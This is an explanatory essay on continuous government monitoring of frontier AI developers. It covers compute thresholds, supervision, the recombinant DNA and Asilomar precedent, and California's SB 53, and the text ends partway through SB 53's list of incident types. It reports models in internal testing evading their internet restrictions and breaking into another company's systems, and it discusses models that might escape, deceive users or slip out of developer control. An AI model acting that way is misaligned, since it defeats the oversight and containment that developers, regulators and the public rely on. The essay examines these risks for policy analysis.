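# Controlling Advanced AI Development by Continuous Regulatory Monitoring

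## What continuous monitoring of AI developers means

Continuous regulatory monitoring would give a government regulator constant information about the work of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The regulator would not have to wait for a model release or a scheduled inspection, and could step in if something looked wrong. Governments already oversee large banks and nuclear power plants in roughly this way. For AI, continuous monitoring is still mostly a proposal, although parts of it exist in voluntary agreements and a few laws.

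Continuous monitoring of AI developers has also become a political question. On 30 November 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for some outside limit on their industry within hours of one another. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made a similar appeal in September. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) observed that eleven weeks later there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

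### From training to release

A developer begins by training a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The developer feeds it enormous amounts of text and computer code and adjusts the parameters until the network is good at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training on this simple task produces surprisingly broad abilities, as Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues observed in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse some requests. The developer then runs capability evaluations, which test what the model can do, especially whether it could cause great harm, such as by helping a novice make a biological weapon. By then, staff are usually already using the model in their own work, which is called internal use. Finally, the developer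 releases the model. Most developers sell access through an app or a programming interface without sharing the parameters, but some release open-weight models, whose parameters are published so that anyone can download and run them.

The size of a training run has a standard measure. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that went into the model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication). A common rule of thumb is

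training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

so a model with a trillion parameters that learns from 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 FLOP. Regulators like the number because a developer can work it out before the run starts. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues suggested compute as a first way of picking out models that might be dangerous, and they mentioned 10^26 FLOP as perhaps more than anyone had used until then. They also gave the reasons not to lean on it too hard. A model's overall performance improves smoothly with more compute, but particular abilities can appear quite suddenly (researchers dispute how often), and better data or algorithms can yield the same ability for fewer operations.

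For years, outside scrutiny of AI developers focused on the release of new models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that independent evaluators mostly tested models through an external interface shortly before release, and so saw little of what went on inside the company. But a model can do harm as soon as it exists. Someone can steal it, or staff may give it access to the company's code and machines. Developers also increasingly use their most capable models to automate parts of their own AI research. In 2026, during internal testing at OpenAI, models got around the restrictions on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. In November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased versions of its Claude models had found a new attack on the mathematics behind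 new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers so much that they formed an emergency review group.

If internal use went far enough, AI systems would do most of the work of building their more capable successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Release-day checks look weakest in this case because several generations of models could follow one another inside a company before the public saw any of them.

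### The 2023 proposal

The idea of regulating AI development as well as release took a recognisable form in July 2023, in "Frontier AI Regulation" by Anderljung and colleagues. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and law, as well as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. "Frontier AI Regulation" describes three problems that ordinary product regulation handles badly. Dangerous capabilities can arise without anyone predicting or noticing them. Safeguards on a released model can fail because users keep finding ways round them. Models also spread. In February 2023 Meta offered the parameters of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and within a week people had posted them on several websites.

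Their remedy had three parts: safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and some means of making developers comply. They described three options for compliance, from weakest to strongest. The first was voluntary certification, which they thought was probably insufficient. The second was a supervisory authority that could demand information, inspect sites, fine companies and publish the names of offenders. The third was a licence, which a company would need before deploying a frontier model and possibly before developing one. The argument for licensing development was that a model can be stolen or used internally before it is released.

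The paper argued that licences would be too heavy a requirement for the models of 2023, and warned that regulation can strengthen the companies already in the lead. Much of the debate since has been about whether its conditions for tougher measures have now been met.

### Supervision

The legal scholar Peter Wills has given the most detailed account of supervision, the middle level of monitoring. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* describes supervision as a combination of wide powers to gather information and discretion over how to use it. Supervisors may read internal documents, sit in on meetings, interview employees at any level and ask for more data when an answer puzzles them. Based on what they learn, they may offer informal advice, require a change, delay a launch or begin formal enforcement.

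The regulator's power to demand information and its discretion to act depend on each other. Deciding what to ask for already requires discretion, and if the regulator can't act on what it learns, it has no leverage and companies will soon stop volunteering awkward facts. For AI, Wills proposes a statute that forbids certain activities, such as training a model above a compute threshold, unless the developer submits to supervision. At first supervisors might do little more than spread good safety practice from one company to another. Later they could delay deployments and, in extreme cases, revoke licences.

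Officials with so much latitude may act arbitrarily, or may drift into serving the firms they oversee instead of the public (regulatory capture). Companies may not know in advance what will satisfy these officials. Wills's longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore argues that supervision is justified only if no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim matters more than the dangers of discretion, and supervision could succeed. Wills holds that frontier AI meets all three conditions. The third is the hardest to be confident about, since nobody has yet supervised an AI developer in this sense.

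### From one-off approval to continuous monitoring

Supervision describes what a regulator may ask and do, but not how often it gets information. That frequency varies across existing and proposed arrangements.

Approval at a single point is one end of the range of oversight. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which borrows from nuclear governance, proposes that companies notify the government before each frontier training run. Later they might have to submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually wait for permission. In 2026 the United States has instead used voluntary checks before release. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let the government evaluate new models before release. A wider scheme of voluntary reviews followed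 in August, though Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the leading companies had not seen its details on the day officials were to brief them.

Periodic audits cover more than a test of one model on one day. An Illinois law, for example, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the law. But much can change in AI development within a year, and a company that knows the audit date can prepare for it. Reviews triggered by an event, such as a serious incident or a big change to a model, partly solve this problem, but only if someone reports the event.

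Monitoring becomes continuous in four ways, which a regulator can combine:

- **Frequent reports.** The developer sends figures weekly or monthly, or even daily: training runs started, computing power used, test results, incidents. Anthropic's own policy framework of 2026 accepts the principle, asking developers to disclose results, risks and incidents "on an ongoing basis".
- **Automated data feeds.** Software passes information straight from the company's systems to the regulator's, for example on activity in data centres or on alerts from the programs that watch internal AI agents. This copes with volumes no human could read. It works only for data in a standard format, and so it misses whatever nobody thought to record.
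- **Unscheduled inquiries.** Supervisors ask for a document, repeat a surprising test or turn up without notice. A company can tailor its behaviour to a fixed form much more easily than to a question it did not expect.
- **Regular meetings.** Supervisors talk to directors, safety staff and engineers often enough to hear about doubts that would never get into a written report.

In practice, the continuous monitoring would be fairly light, supplemented by deeper examinations of particular topics. An embedded evaluator could carry out several of these examinations at once. This is an independent assessor with access to a developer's systems, staff and documents like that of an employee. Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to run continuously, and accept periodic visits only as a stopgap. The first two, both in 2026, lasted three weeks and six days respectively. The evaluators came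 from private research organisations, so their work counts as regulatory monitoring only if their findings reach a regulator.

### Three meanings of control

Debates about "controlling" AI development often conflate three powers. The first is knowing what developers are doing. The second is correcting it, by making a company fix a weak safeguard, tighten its security or withdraw a model. The third, and most ambitious, is deciding how fast development goes, or whether it goes ahead at all. A government can have the first power without the others. For example, it could receive excellent daily reports on a training run but have no legal authority to interrupt it.

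Six companies signed a promising but limited agreement at the White House on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists its terms: robust internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess them, and a board committee at each company to read the auditors' reports. These terms inform the boards but leave correction to the companies. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". It gave no regulator the power to order anything, though its text acknowledged that such steps might later become law.

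*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that goes further. Three of its five principles (risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators) mostly produce knowledge. The other two (speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and a pace for the frontier as a whole) concern the rate of progress. Pacing here means limiting how fast capabilities advance without stopping development.

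All three powers apply to companies, and they don't ensure that the companies can control their own models. Even complete authority over a developer would be of little use to a regulator if the developer had lost control of the system.

For monitoring to keep development under control, four conditions have to hold:

1. **The regulator sees what matters.** This includes internal use and unreleased models, and it depends heavily on what companies choose to record and pass on.
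2. **It understands what it sees.** Dangerous abilities can go unnoticed even by the people who built the model, and a regulator will usually know less than they do.
3. **It can act in time.** A correct warning is of little use if the model has already escaped, or if the legal order takes months and the next model takes weeks.
4. **It reaches every developer that matters.** That means undeclared projects, foreign companies and people who modify downloaded models, as well as the handful of well-known firms.

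Monitoring can fail if any one of these is weak, even if the others are strong. For example, monitoring three companies perfectly does not show what another, unmonitored company is doing.

### Why people reach for biotechnology

In biology, as in AI, danger can arise in the laboratory long before anyone sells a product, and the people doing the work are best placed to judge it. Anderljung and colleagues pointed to the US Federal Select Agent Program, which requires laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens or toxins to register with the government, follow handling rules, undergo security checks and submit to inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* likewise compares permission for training runs with permission for high-risk biological experiments. Biologists also have a record of restraint. Scientists helped to write the recombinant DNA rules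 of the 1970s, and the field has a norm against heritable gene editing, which means changing the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm in ways that descendants can inherit.

One weakness of the comparison with pathogens is that nobody can list dangerous AI models before they exist. A government can list dangerous pathogens by name because biologists know what they do, but an AI regulator would have to discover what is dangerous while the developer is still making it.

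### The main camps

Some people think monitoring is enough, at least for now. Wills wants governments to build expertise and an early-warning system and to hold off on rigid rules, partly because many of the gravest risks were, in his word, "speculative". The break-in at Hugging Face has made it harder to describe the risk of models escaping their restraints that way. The White House accord is a weaker version of this approach, in which companies monitor themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should have that job, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race it proposed to slow.

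Amodei is among those who want to combine monitoring with limits on the speed of AI development, and his position has hardened quickly. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he was asking for mandatory testing and said more aggressive rules might be needed later. By November he wanted the pace of development regulated, but still called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* makes a related proposal to keep building AI but limit how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. ControlAI, a campaign group, would add licences and let a regulator prohibit particular dangerous behaviours, even in models too small to fall under the main rules.

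Others want a halt, and for them monitoring is mainly a way to check that everyone has stopped. According to VandeHei and Allen, they include some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who would stop training new models entirely. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes Team Human, a public campaign that asks only for an international agreement to slow down.

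The last camp thinks such regulation is harmful or futile. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large laboratories can absorb its fixed costs and start-ups cannot. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks had already dismissed the September alarm as a political ploy and suggested that the event that set it off, an Anthropic researcher's resignation, was "orchestrated". Whatever one makes of the motives, the point about costs deserves an answer, and the usual one is a compute threshold, which exempts small firms. But safety advocates have long worried about small models too, especially those that people can download and strip of their safeguards, and exempting start-ups also reduces what the regulator can see.

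## Taking lessons from the rules for recombinant DNA

One possible model for an AI regulator is the way biologists and the US government dealt with recombinant DNA in the 1970s. Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms, then usually put it into a bacterium, which copies it as it grows. Biologists voluntarily stopped some of these experiments in 1974, met to discuss the risks in 1975, and from 1976 worked under federal guidelines that became looser as the danger came to look smaller. The precedent is attractive because the researchers raised the concerns themselves and their field still flourished. But it depended on conditions that mostly don't hold for AI, and historians disagree about how well it worked even for biology.

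### The pause and the Asilomar meeting

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He also planned to put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but postponed that step after a microbiologist at another laboratory telephoned to object. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) tells the story in detail. Donald Fredrickson was himself a participant, as he later ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that paid for much of this research.

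Within two years a new enzyme had made it much easier to cut and join DNA, and other biologists began to worry too. In July 1974 a committee Berg had gathered published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin-making abilities they did not already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to other viral DNA or to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. The letter also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* describes this as the first time scientists in any discipline had voluntarily stopped experiments in a new field.

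The meeting was held in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 scientists attended from a list that Berg drew up, some 90 of them American. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they filed no stories until it was over. The discussion was technical, and often bad-tempered because each group of specialists suspected that outsiders would restrict its work the most. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge in England, urged the scientists to disable the organisms as well as seal the laboratories, so that anything that escaped would die.

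On the third evening a panel of lawyers described how the courts might treat a laboratory accident. One of them suggested that the secretary of labor might get the final say over experiments. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. The organisers spent the night writing a statement, and the next day the participants accepted it with only four or five votes against. James Watson, who had helped launch the pause, was one of the opponents.

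### Matching an experiment to its containment

A day later the new NIH advisory committee met for the first time and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. NIH did not issue detailed guidelines until June 1976. NIH (1976) described them as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations and planned to send them to about 25,000 grantees and contractors. Thirteen of the advisory committee's fourteen members that summer were scientists, and the other was a professor of public affairs.

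Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, sets out the rules. A biologist planning an experiment with *E. coli* had to work through them roughly as follows:

1. Check that the guidelines allow the experiment at all. They deferred six kinds, including those that used DNA from the more dangerous pathogens, those that deliberately built in genes for very powerful toxins, and any release of a modified organism into the environment.
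2. Identify the foreign DNA. Its source and nature determined how much physical and biological containment the experiment needed.
3. Find a laboratory at the right physical level. P1 meant ordinary good practice with microbes. P2 and P3 progressively added equipment and precautions, such as safety cabinets and air pressure lower than in the rest of the building. P4 meant an isolated facility designed for maximum containment.
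4. Choose a host at the right biological level. EK1 was K-12, a standard laboratory strain that does not normally settle in the gut, with existing plasmids or viruses to carry the new DNA. EK2 was a version that scientists had crippled further, so that in laboratory tests the DNA survived outside special conditions no more than about once in 100 million cases. EK3 required confirmation in animals, including humans or other primates.

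The two kinds of containment backed each other up, and every permitted experiment needed some of both. The director of NIH had to certify each EK2 or EK3 system after the advisory committee had examined the data, so a biologist's own claim that a strain was safe was not enough. By January 1977 NIH had certified only a few EK2 systems, and nobody had yet submitted an EK3 one.

Institutions did much of the routine checking through their own biohazard committees, which NIH required, while the national committee advised on certification and revised the rules. As the Congressional Research Service (1982) explained, the guidelines were not law, but an agency could enforce them through the funding it gave researchers. At first they bound only NIH-supported work, but other federal agencies later agreed to require them too. This system fell short of continuous monitoring because NIH decided the categories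 in advance and left institutions largely responsible for making sure people followed them.

The categories were partly guesswork. At Asilomar, one working group treated mammalian DNA as especially suspect because it seemed more likely to carry human pathogens. Nobody knew whether this was right, and the experiments that could settle the question were the ones feared to be dangerous. NIH therefore set the containment levels high and reviewed the guidelines at least once a year. A compute threshold for AI is a similar guess, because it uses compute as a proxy for a danger that nobody can yet measure directly.

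The evidence proved reassuring. In 1977 a meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, led biologists to dismiss the fear that K-12 might become a dangerous gut pathogen, and at the end of 1978 NIH substantially relaxed the rules. Over the next few years, according to *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops*, NIH decentralised their administration, cut duplicate reviews and exempted some types of experiment. From 1979 the advisory committee also drew on a wider range of people.

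### What companies and cities did

Companies that took no federal money did not have to follow the guidelines. Congress debated extending them to private research but never did. *Pathogen Security*, a defence of scientific self-governance, counts it as a success that scientists avoided restrictive legislation, and notes that use of the guidelines spread beyond government-funded institutions. But this exemption soon became important as commercial work grew. Scheffler (2025) reports in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that such work came to account for at least 95% of the use of recombinant DNA techniques.

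Cities filled part of the gap. In 1976 Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, found out from a newspaper article. The city council imposed a three-month moratorium and appointed a review board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor. The board's report led to a 1977 ordinance that banned P4 research, required strict compliance with the NIH guidelines and created a city biohazards committee. David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, complained that the ordinance banned work that he wanted to do and that NIH allowed.

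A company could go elsewhere. Some Californian firms chose towns with few rules, and one of Biogen's founders did important cloning experiments in a British biological warfare laboratory for fear of delays in Cambridge. Yet in 1980 Biogen chose Cambridge for its American laboratory, because its scientists wanted to be near Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the political fight there was already over. Another firm, the Genetics Institute, tried Somerville and then Boston, neither of which had any rules when the company arrived. Hundreds of anxious residents came to hearings, and by 1982 the firm had settled in Cambridge too.

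Scheffler's explanation is that laboratories were expensive and companies needed loans to build them. Lenders could tolerate strict rules but worried about sudden public opposition. When Cambridge revised its ordinance in 1981, Biogen accepted health monitoring, inspections and fees, but objected to renewing its permit every year, because the city might then shut a plant that had cost millions. The city and Biogen settled on an annual inspection instead. AI developers may well react the same way to the discretion that Wills wants to give supervisors, because it would create the same sort of uncertainty.

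Cambridge also shows that oversight can lapse when nothing goes wrong. By 1979 the biohazards committee had lost too many members to function. The council had accidentally repealed the ordinance in 1978. This came to light only when Biogen wrote to ask about the rules, and the city then rebuilt its system because the company wanted one.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, is the fullest comparison of the two technologies. It compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and considers which features made each easier or harder to govern. At the time of Asilomar, genetic engineering posed serious risks and the field cost little to enter, but it involved physical things that governments could control.

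Vermeer then matches the precedents to possible futures for AI. If AI is dangerous, expensive and dependent on hardware that governments can track, nuclear governance is the better guide. If it poses little risk, the looser governance of the internet may be enough. Genetic engineering is the useful precedent if AI is dangerous but cheap to develop, because governments have less to control and must rely more on researchers' shared norms. Today's most capable models look more like the nuclear case, but modified open-weight models look more like the genetic engineering case, so that precedent may be most relevant to the developers who would be hardest for a regulator to monitor.

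| | Recombinant DNA in the mid-1970s | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of entry | Low: small-scale equipment in ordinary laboratories, though high-containment rooms were scarce | Very high for a new frontier model, low for modifying an open-weight one |
| Physical things to track | Cell cultures and special laboratories | Chips and data centres; the model itself is a file that anyone with access can copy |
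| Agreement on the danger | Broad among researchers, who argued mainly about how strict to be | Some among the leading companies, little in politics |
| Containing an experiment | Sealed rooms and crippled bacteria | Restrictions on a model's access to other computers, which have already failed |
| Who pays | Largely governments | Largely private investors and customers |
| Commercial pressure | Slight when the pause began | Intense |
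| Size of the risk | Smaller than feared | Unknown |

For a regulator, the most important difference is probably funding. NIH could impose rules without a new law because laboratories wanted its grants. Frontier developers do not depend on government grants, so a regulator would need a statute or some other leverage. Local control, as in Cambridge, is one possibility, since data centres also need land, permits and local utility connections. But a city can control a building without learning much about the models inside it, and the developer can often do its computing elsewhere.

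The timing of commercial pressure was also unusually favourable to regulation. Vermeer lists private leadership of research as a similarity between AI and genetic engineering, but this fits recent gene technology better than that of the 1970s, when universities did most of the early work on recombinant DNA. Biogen was founded in 1978, when the guidelines were already in force, and the new industry had to adapt to them. With AI the industry came first, so a regulator would be asking some very valuable companies to give up freedoms they already have.

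Biologists could also pause a small part of their work and carry on with the rest. The 1974 letter named two types of experiment, and Vermeer quotes Berg's later claim that academic and industrial laboratories universally observed the moratorium. AI development is harder to divide this way, because the training run that might produce a dangerous model is often the same one that would produce a profitable one. Vermeer points out that even many signatories of a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development ignored it. He thought a moratorium was unlikely to succeed without agreement on the risks, though a frightening incident might change this. The incidents of 2026 have not yet produced general agreement. Even with agreement, a pact among a few American companies would not bind their foreign competitors.

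AI developers can copy physical containment by testing a model on computers with limited access to the internet. Biological containment is harder to copy. Scientists had worked with K-12 for decades and could disable it without losing what they needed for their experiments. But a frontier model is valuable because it is good at many things, including, increasingly, finding weaknesses in software. Unlike bacteria, it might use that skill to look for a way out. Some mistakes in biology were also forgivable. In 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of modified bacteria down a sink, and the company assured the public that the organism was not dangerous. If a powerful model got out, the developer could not count on the copies disappearing on their own.

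The biologists could also concentrate on accidents, because states were already dealing with biological weapons. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the Biological Weapons Convention came into force only a month after Asilomar. Vermeer classes the genetic engineering of the 1970s as having no dual use, meaning no significant military as well as civilian application, but he does so because he treats biological weapons separately. An AI regulator would have to deal with accidents, criminals and hostile governments together, often for the same model.

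Fifteen years after Asilomar, none of the hazards that people debated there had appeared, according to Fredrickson. Containment may have prevented them, but the rules were relaxed without any disaster, which suggests that most were never very likely. This makes the episode a poor test of whether such a system could hold back a real danger. NIH showed that a regulator could start with strict rules and loosen them as good news arrived, but an AI regulator might have to tighten its rules on a rich industry as the news got worse.

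Some lessons carry over to AI. Vermeer emphasises the value of trusted bodies, such as the National Academies, that can turn researchers' concerns into agreed guidelines. He suggests that they and the National Institute of Standards and Technology could do this for AI in the United States. The practice of starting with cautious categories and revisiting them every year would also suit a fast-changing technology, although a year may be too long for AI. Professional agreement on recombinant DNA worked best when it was backed by federal funding or a city ordinance.

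### Was Asilomar a success?

Asilomar is highly regarded. Even a critical essay, the Center for Genetics and Society's *Money and murder*, acknowledges that the name has come to stand for scientists reaching consensus on a difficult subject. In its history of the rules for human genome editing, *Governing with public engagement* observes that Berg and Baltimore themselves treated Asilomar as a case of scientists taking responsibility for their discoveries before making them.

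Critics, prominent among them the science and society scholars J. Benjamin Hurlbut and Sheila Jasanoff, think the scientists took responsibility for too narrow a question. In their view, experts at Asilomar reduced a wide public issue to laboratory safety, which they were best qualified to discuss, and so left the public to react to a problem that others had already defined. The discussion left out whether people should alter living things in this way, who should benefit, and who should decide. *Getting democracy wrong*, a 2024 article, applies a similar criticism to the Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published in 2017 after a meeting at the same place. It argues that the Asilomar model restricts public engagement and strengthens industry's control over the rules for AI.

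Fredrickson's account is sympathetic to the organisers but gives the critics a good deal of support. The activist group Science for the People sent the meeting an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not regulate the technology wisely on their own. The participants received copies but never formally discussed it. Berg later recalled that the organisers had encouraged non-scientists to join in. A few lawyers spoke and the journalists listened, but the listed participants were overwhelmingly working biologists, most of whom had a direct interest in getting back to work.

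The historians Aidinoff and Kaiser make a different objection in *We've Been Here Before*. They think admirers of Asilomar credit it with the work of a much larger public process, in which it played only a small part. In Cambridge the review board met in public twice a week through the autumn of 1976, heard from scientists and their opponents, and added regular inspections that the federal guidelines did not require. Residents of Ann Arbor, Princeton, San Diego and several other cities also debated their own rules. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, the pair's shorter essay in Issues in Science and Technology, concludes that researchers' voluntary moratoria have rarely if ever been enough, especially once a technology leaves the laboratory. Aidinoff and Kaiser credit the public process with building the trust that helped Cambridge become a centre of biotechnology. That may be a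 little generous, since Biogen wanted to be in Cambridge mainly because it was close to Harvard and MIT. The city's success therefore shows only that strict local rules need not drive an industry away.

Fredrickson defends the Asilomar meeting, arguing that it is unfair to judge it by what people learned afterwards, and that neither the absence of disasters nor the benefits of the research should count for or against it. NIH could also point out that it kept working on the guidelines after Asilomar. Over the next sixteen months it discussed them at public meetings, consulted people from law, ethics, consumer affairs and environmental protection, and settled on stricter rules than the scientists had proposed. *Pathogen Security* adds that guidelines are easier than laws to update as scientific judgements of risk change, which is how NIH was able to relax them.

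The best defence of asking a narrow question is that people could answer it. Vermeer thinks that biologists agreed in the 1970s largely because they confined themselves to technical problems and safety, whereas later arguments over editing human embryos brought in ethics and produced much less agreement. Even the Cambridge residents' board, which was independent of the scientists, decided that the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering were beyond its remit. An AI regulator could also leave such issues out. People would probably agree more easily on how to secure a dangerous model than on whether anyone should build one, but many of those now calling for limits on AI care most about whether it should be built.

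## Deciding which developers to cover and what they must report

The NIH guidelines applied to anyone who took NIH's money. An AI law has no such existing criterion, so legislators have to define which developers it covers. They can set a threshold for models, usually in training compute, and regulate anyone who trains a model above it. Or they can set a threshold for companies, usually in revenue or research spending, and regulate those companies' activities more broadly. California, whose law other states have copied, uses both kinds of threshold.

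Some legislators have preferred to regulate particular uses of AI, such as hiring or lending. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that this burdens too many people and misses the main dangers. Under one Texas bill, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment of the site's algorithm. And if a model learns during training to deceive people, its users can do little about it.

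### Covering models

A developer can check a compute threshold with simple arithmetic. Suppose a company plans a model with 400 billion parameters and wants to train it on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, the training compute is about

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. California's threshold for a frontier model is ten times higher, according to MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again*. A model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP would therefore face the Act's strictest duties but would not count as a frontier model in California.

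Neither number marks the point where models become dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan found nothing in the research literature to suggest that models above 10^26 FLOP are especially likely to cause a catastrophe. That threshold appeared in SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Most of the bill's supporters defended the threshold as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4. Laws often use rough proxies, but this one gets worse over time.

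Compute thresholds become less effective as training becomes more efficient. If better algorithms gave a developer the same abilities for a quarter of the compute, the model in the example would need only 9 × 10^24 FLOP. It would then fall below both thresholds but be just as dangerous. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek's latest models would fall below California's threshold, although US government tests found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar American models. Only a few models were thought to be above 10^26 FLOP at that time. The price of computing is also falling, so more ordinary developers can afford to cross a fixed threshold. SB 1047 therefore included a second condition, that the compute must have cost at least $100 million.

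Training after the initial run causes a different problem. When legislators first took up compute thresholds, about 99% of training compute went into teaching the model to predict the next token. By 2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers put the share of later training at 10 to 20%, and many expected it to grow. If a model's initial training uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP and later training makes up 1% of the total, the total is about 9.1 × 10^25, just under California's threshold. If later training makes up 20%, the total is about 1.1 × 10^26, just over the threshold. California counts fine-tuning towards the total, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises state laws, so a model can become a frontier model after its developer has started using it.

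Computing power also improves a model's answers when it is used after training, and thresholds based on training compute don't count this use. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It did better on many tasks the longer it was allowed to think. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. They also ask whether a system of dozens or hundreds of small models working together is safer than one big model just because each small model took less compute to train.

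Even counting the training compute is harder than the formula suggests. Developers often use one model to write training data for another, and a law must say whether that computing counts. It must also say whether to count computing lost when a run crashes and restarts from an earlier point, or used in experimental training that achieves nothing. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, nearly all its computing might count as training. States can settle these questions, but they may do so differently, and a company with a model near the threshold has a reason to prefer whichever counting method keeps it below.

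Developers are usually the ones who would find dangerous abilities in their models. If the rules covered any model with such abilities, instead of relying on the proxy, developers would have a good reason not to look.

### Covering companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. Their main argument is that the leading companies and their spending change much more slowly than models do. A legislator who knows little about machine learning can also follow spending more easily than training methods.

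Company coverage also addresses dangers that do not come from any single model. A developer might fail to protect a powerful new algorithm from theft by a foreign government. It might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Two of its models might be dangerous only in combination, for instance if one is a very capable agent and the other, much weaker, has access to unpublished data on biological threats. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug manufacturers, because a bank's products can become risky overnight if its own processes fail. A manufacturer's actions do not usually make a drug more dangerous after it has left the factory.

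This argument suits continuous monitoring well, since a regulator watching a company does not have to wait for a new model to cross a threshold. But company thresholds have gaps too. A revenue threshold would miss a laboratory that raises billions from investors and sells nothing. A spending threshold would cover that laboratory but needs a definition of research spending, which companies could try to get around by moving costs between subsidiaries. Neither would cover a small group that modifies someone else's open-weight model. Newsom gave the risk from small developers as one of his reasons for vetoing SB 1047, according to MultiState.

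California's current law, SB 53, defines two groups of developers. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. All frontier developers have some duties, and the large ones have more. According to the law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, smaller developers may need to be covered later.

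The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a definition can be so broad that it regulates fairly harmless models or so narrow that it misses dangerous ones. Under SB 53, California's technology department is to review the definitions every year from 2027. The department can only recommend changes, so the legislature still has to pass any correction.

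### What the laws require

SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, gets information out of developers in four ways.

- **A published framework.** Each large developer explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, secures unreleased models and responds to incidents. It writes the framework itself and must then follow it. Among other things, Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) notes, the framework must cover how the company reviews a model before extensive internal use.
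- **A report with each new model.** Every frontier developer publishes one. Much of it is basic, such as the release date and the languages the model supports, but large developers must also summarise their risk assessments.
- **A confidential summary of internal use.** Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) an assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models. The California Legislature's analysis gives the timing as every three months, or another reasonable schedule.
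- **Incident reports.** Every frontier developer must tell OES about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. The statute, California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), lists four kinds:

1. Somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's parameters without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
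2. A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
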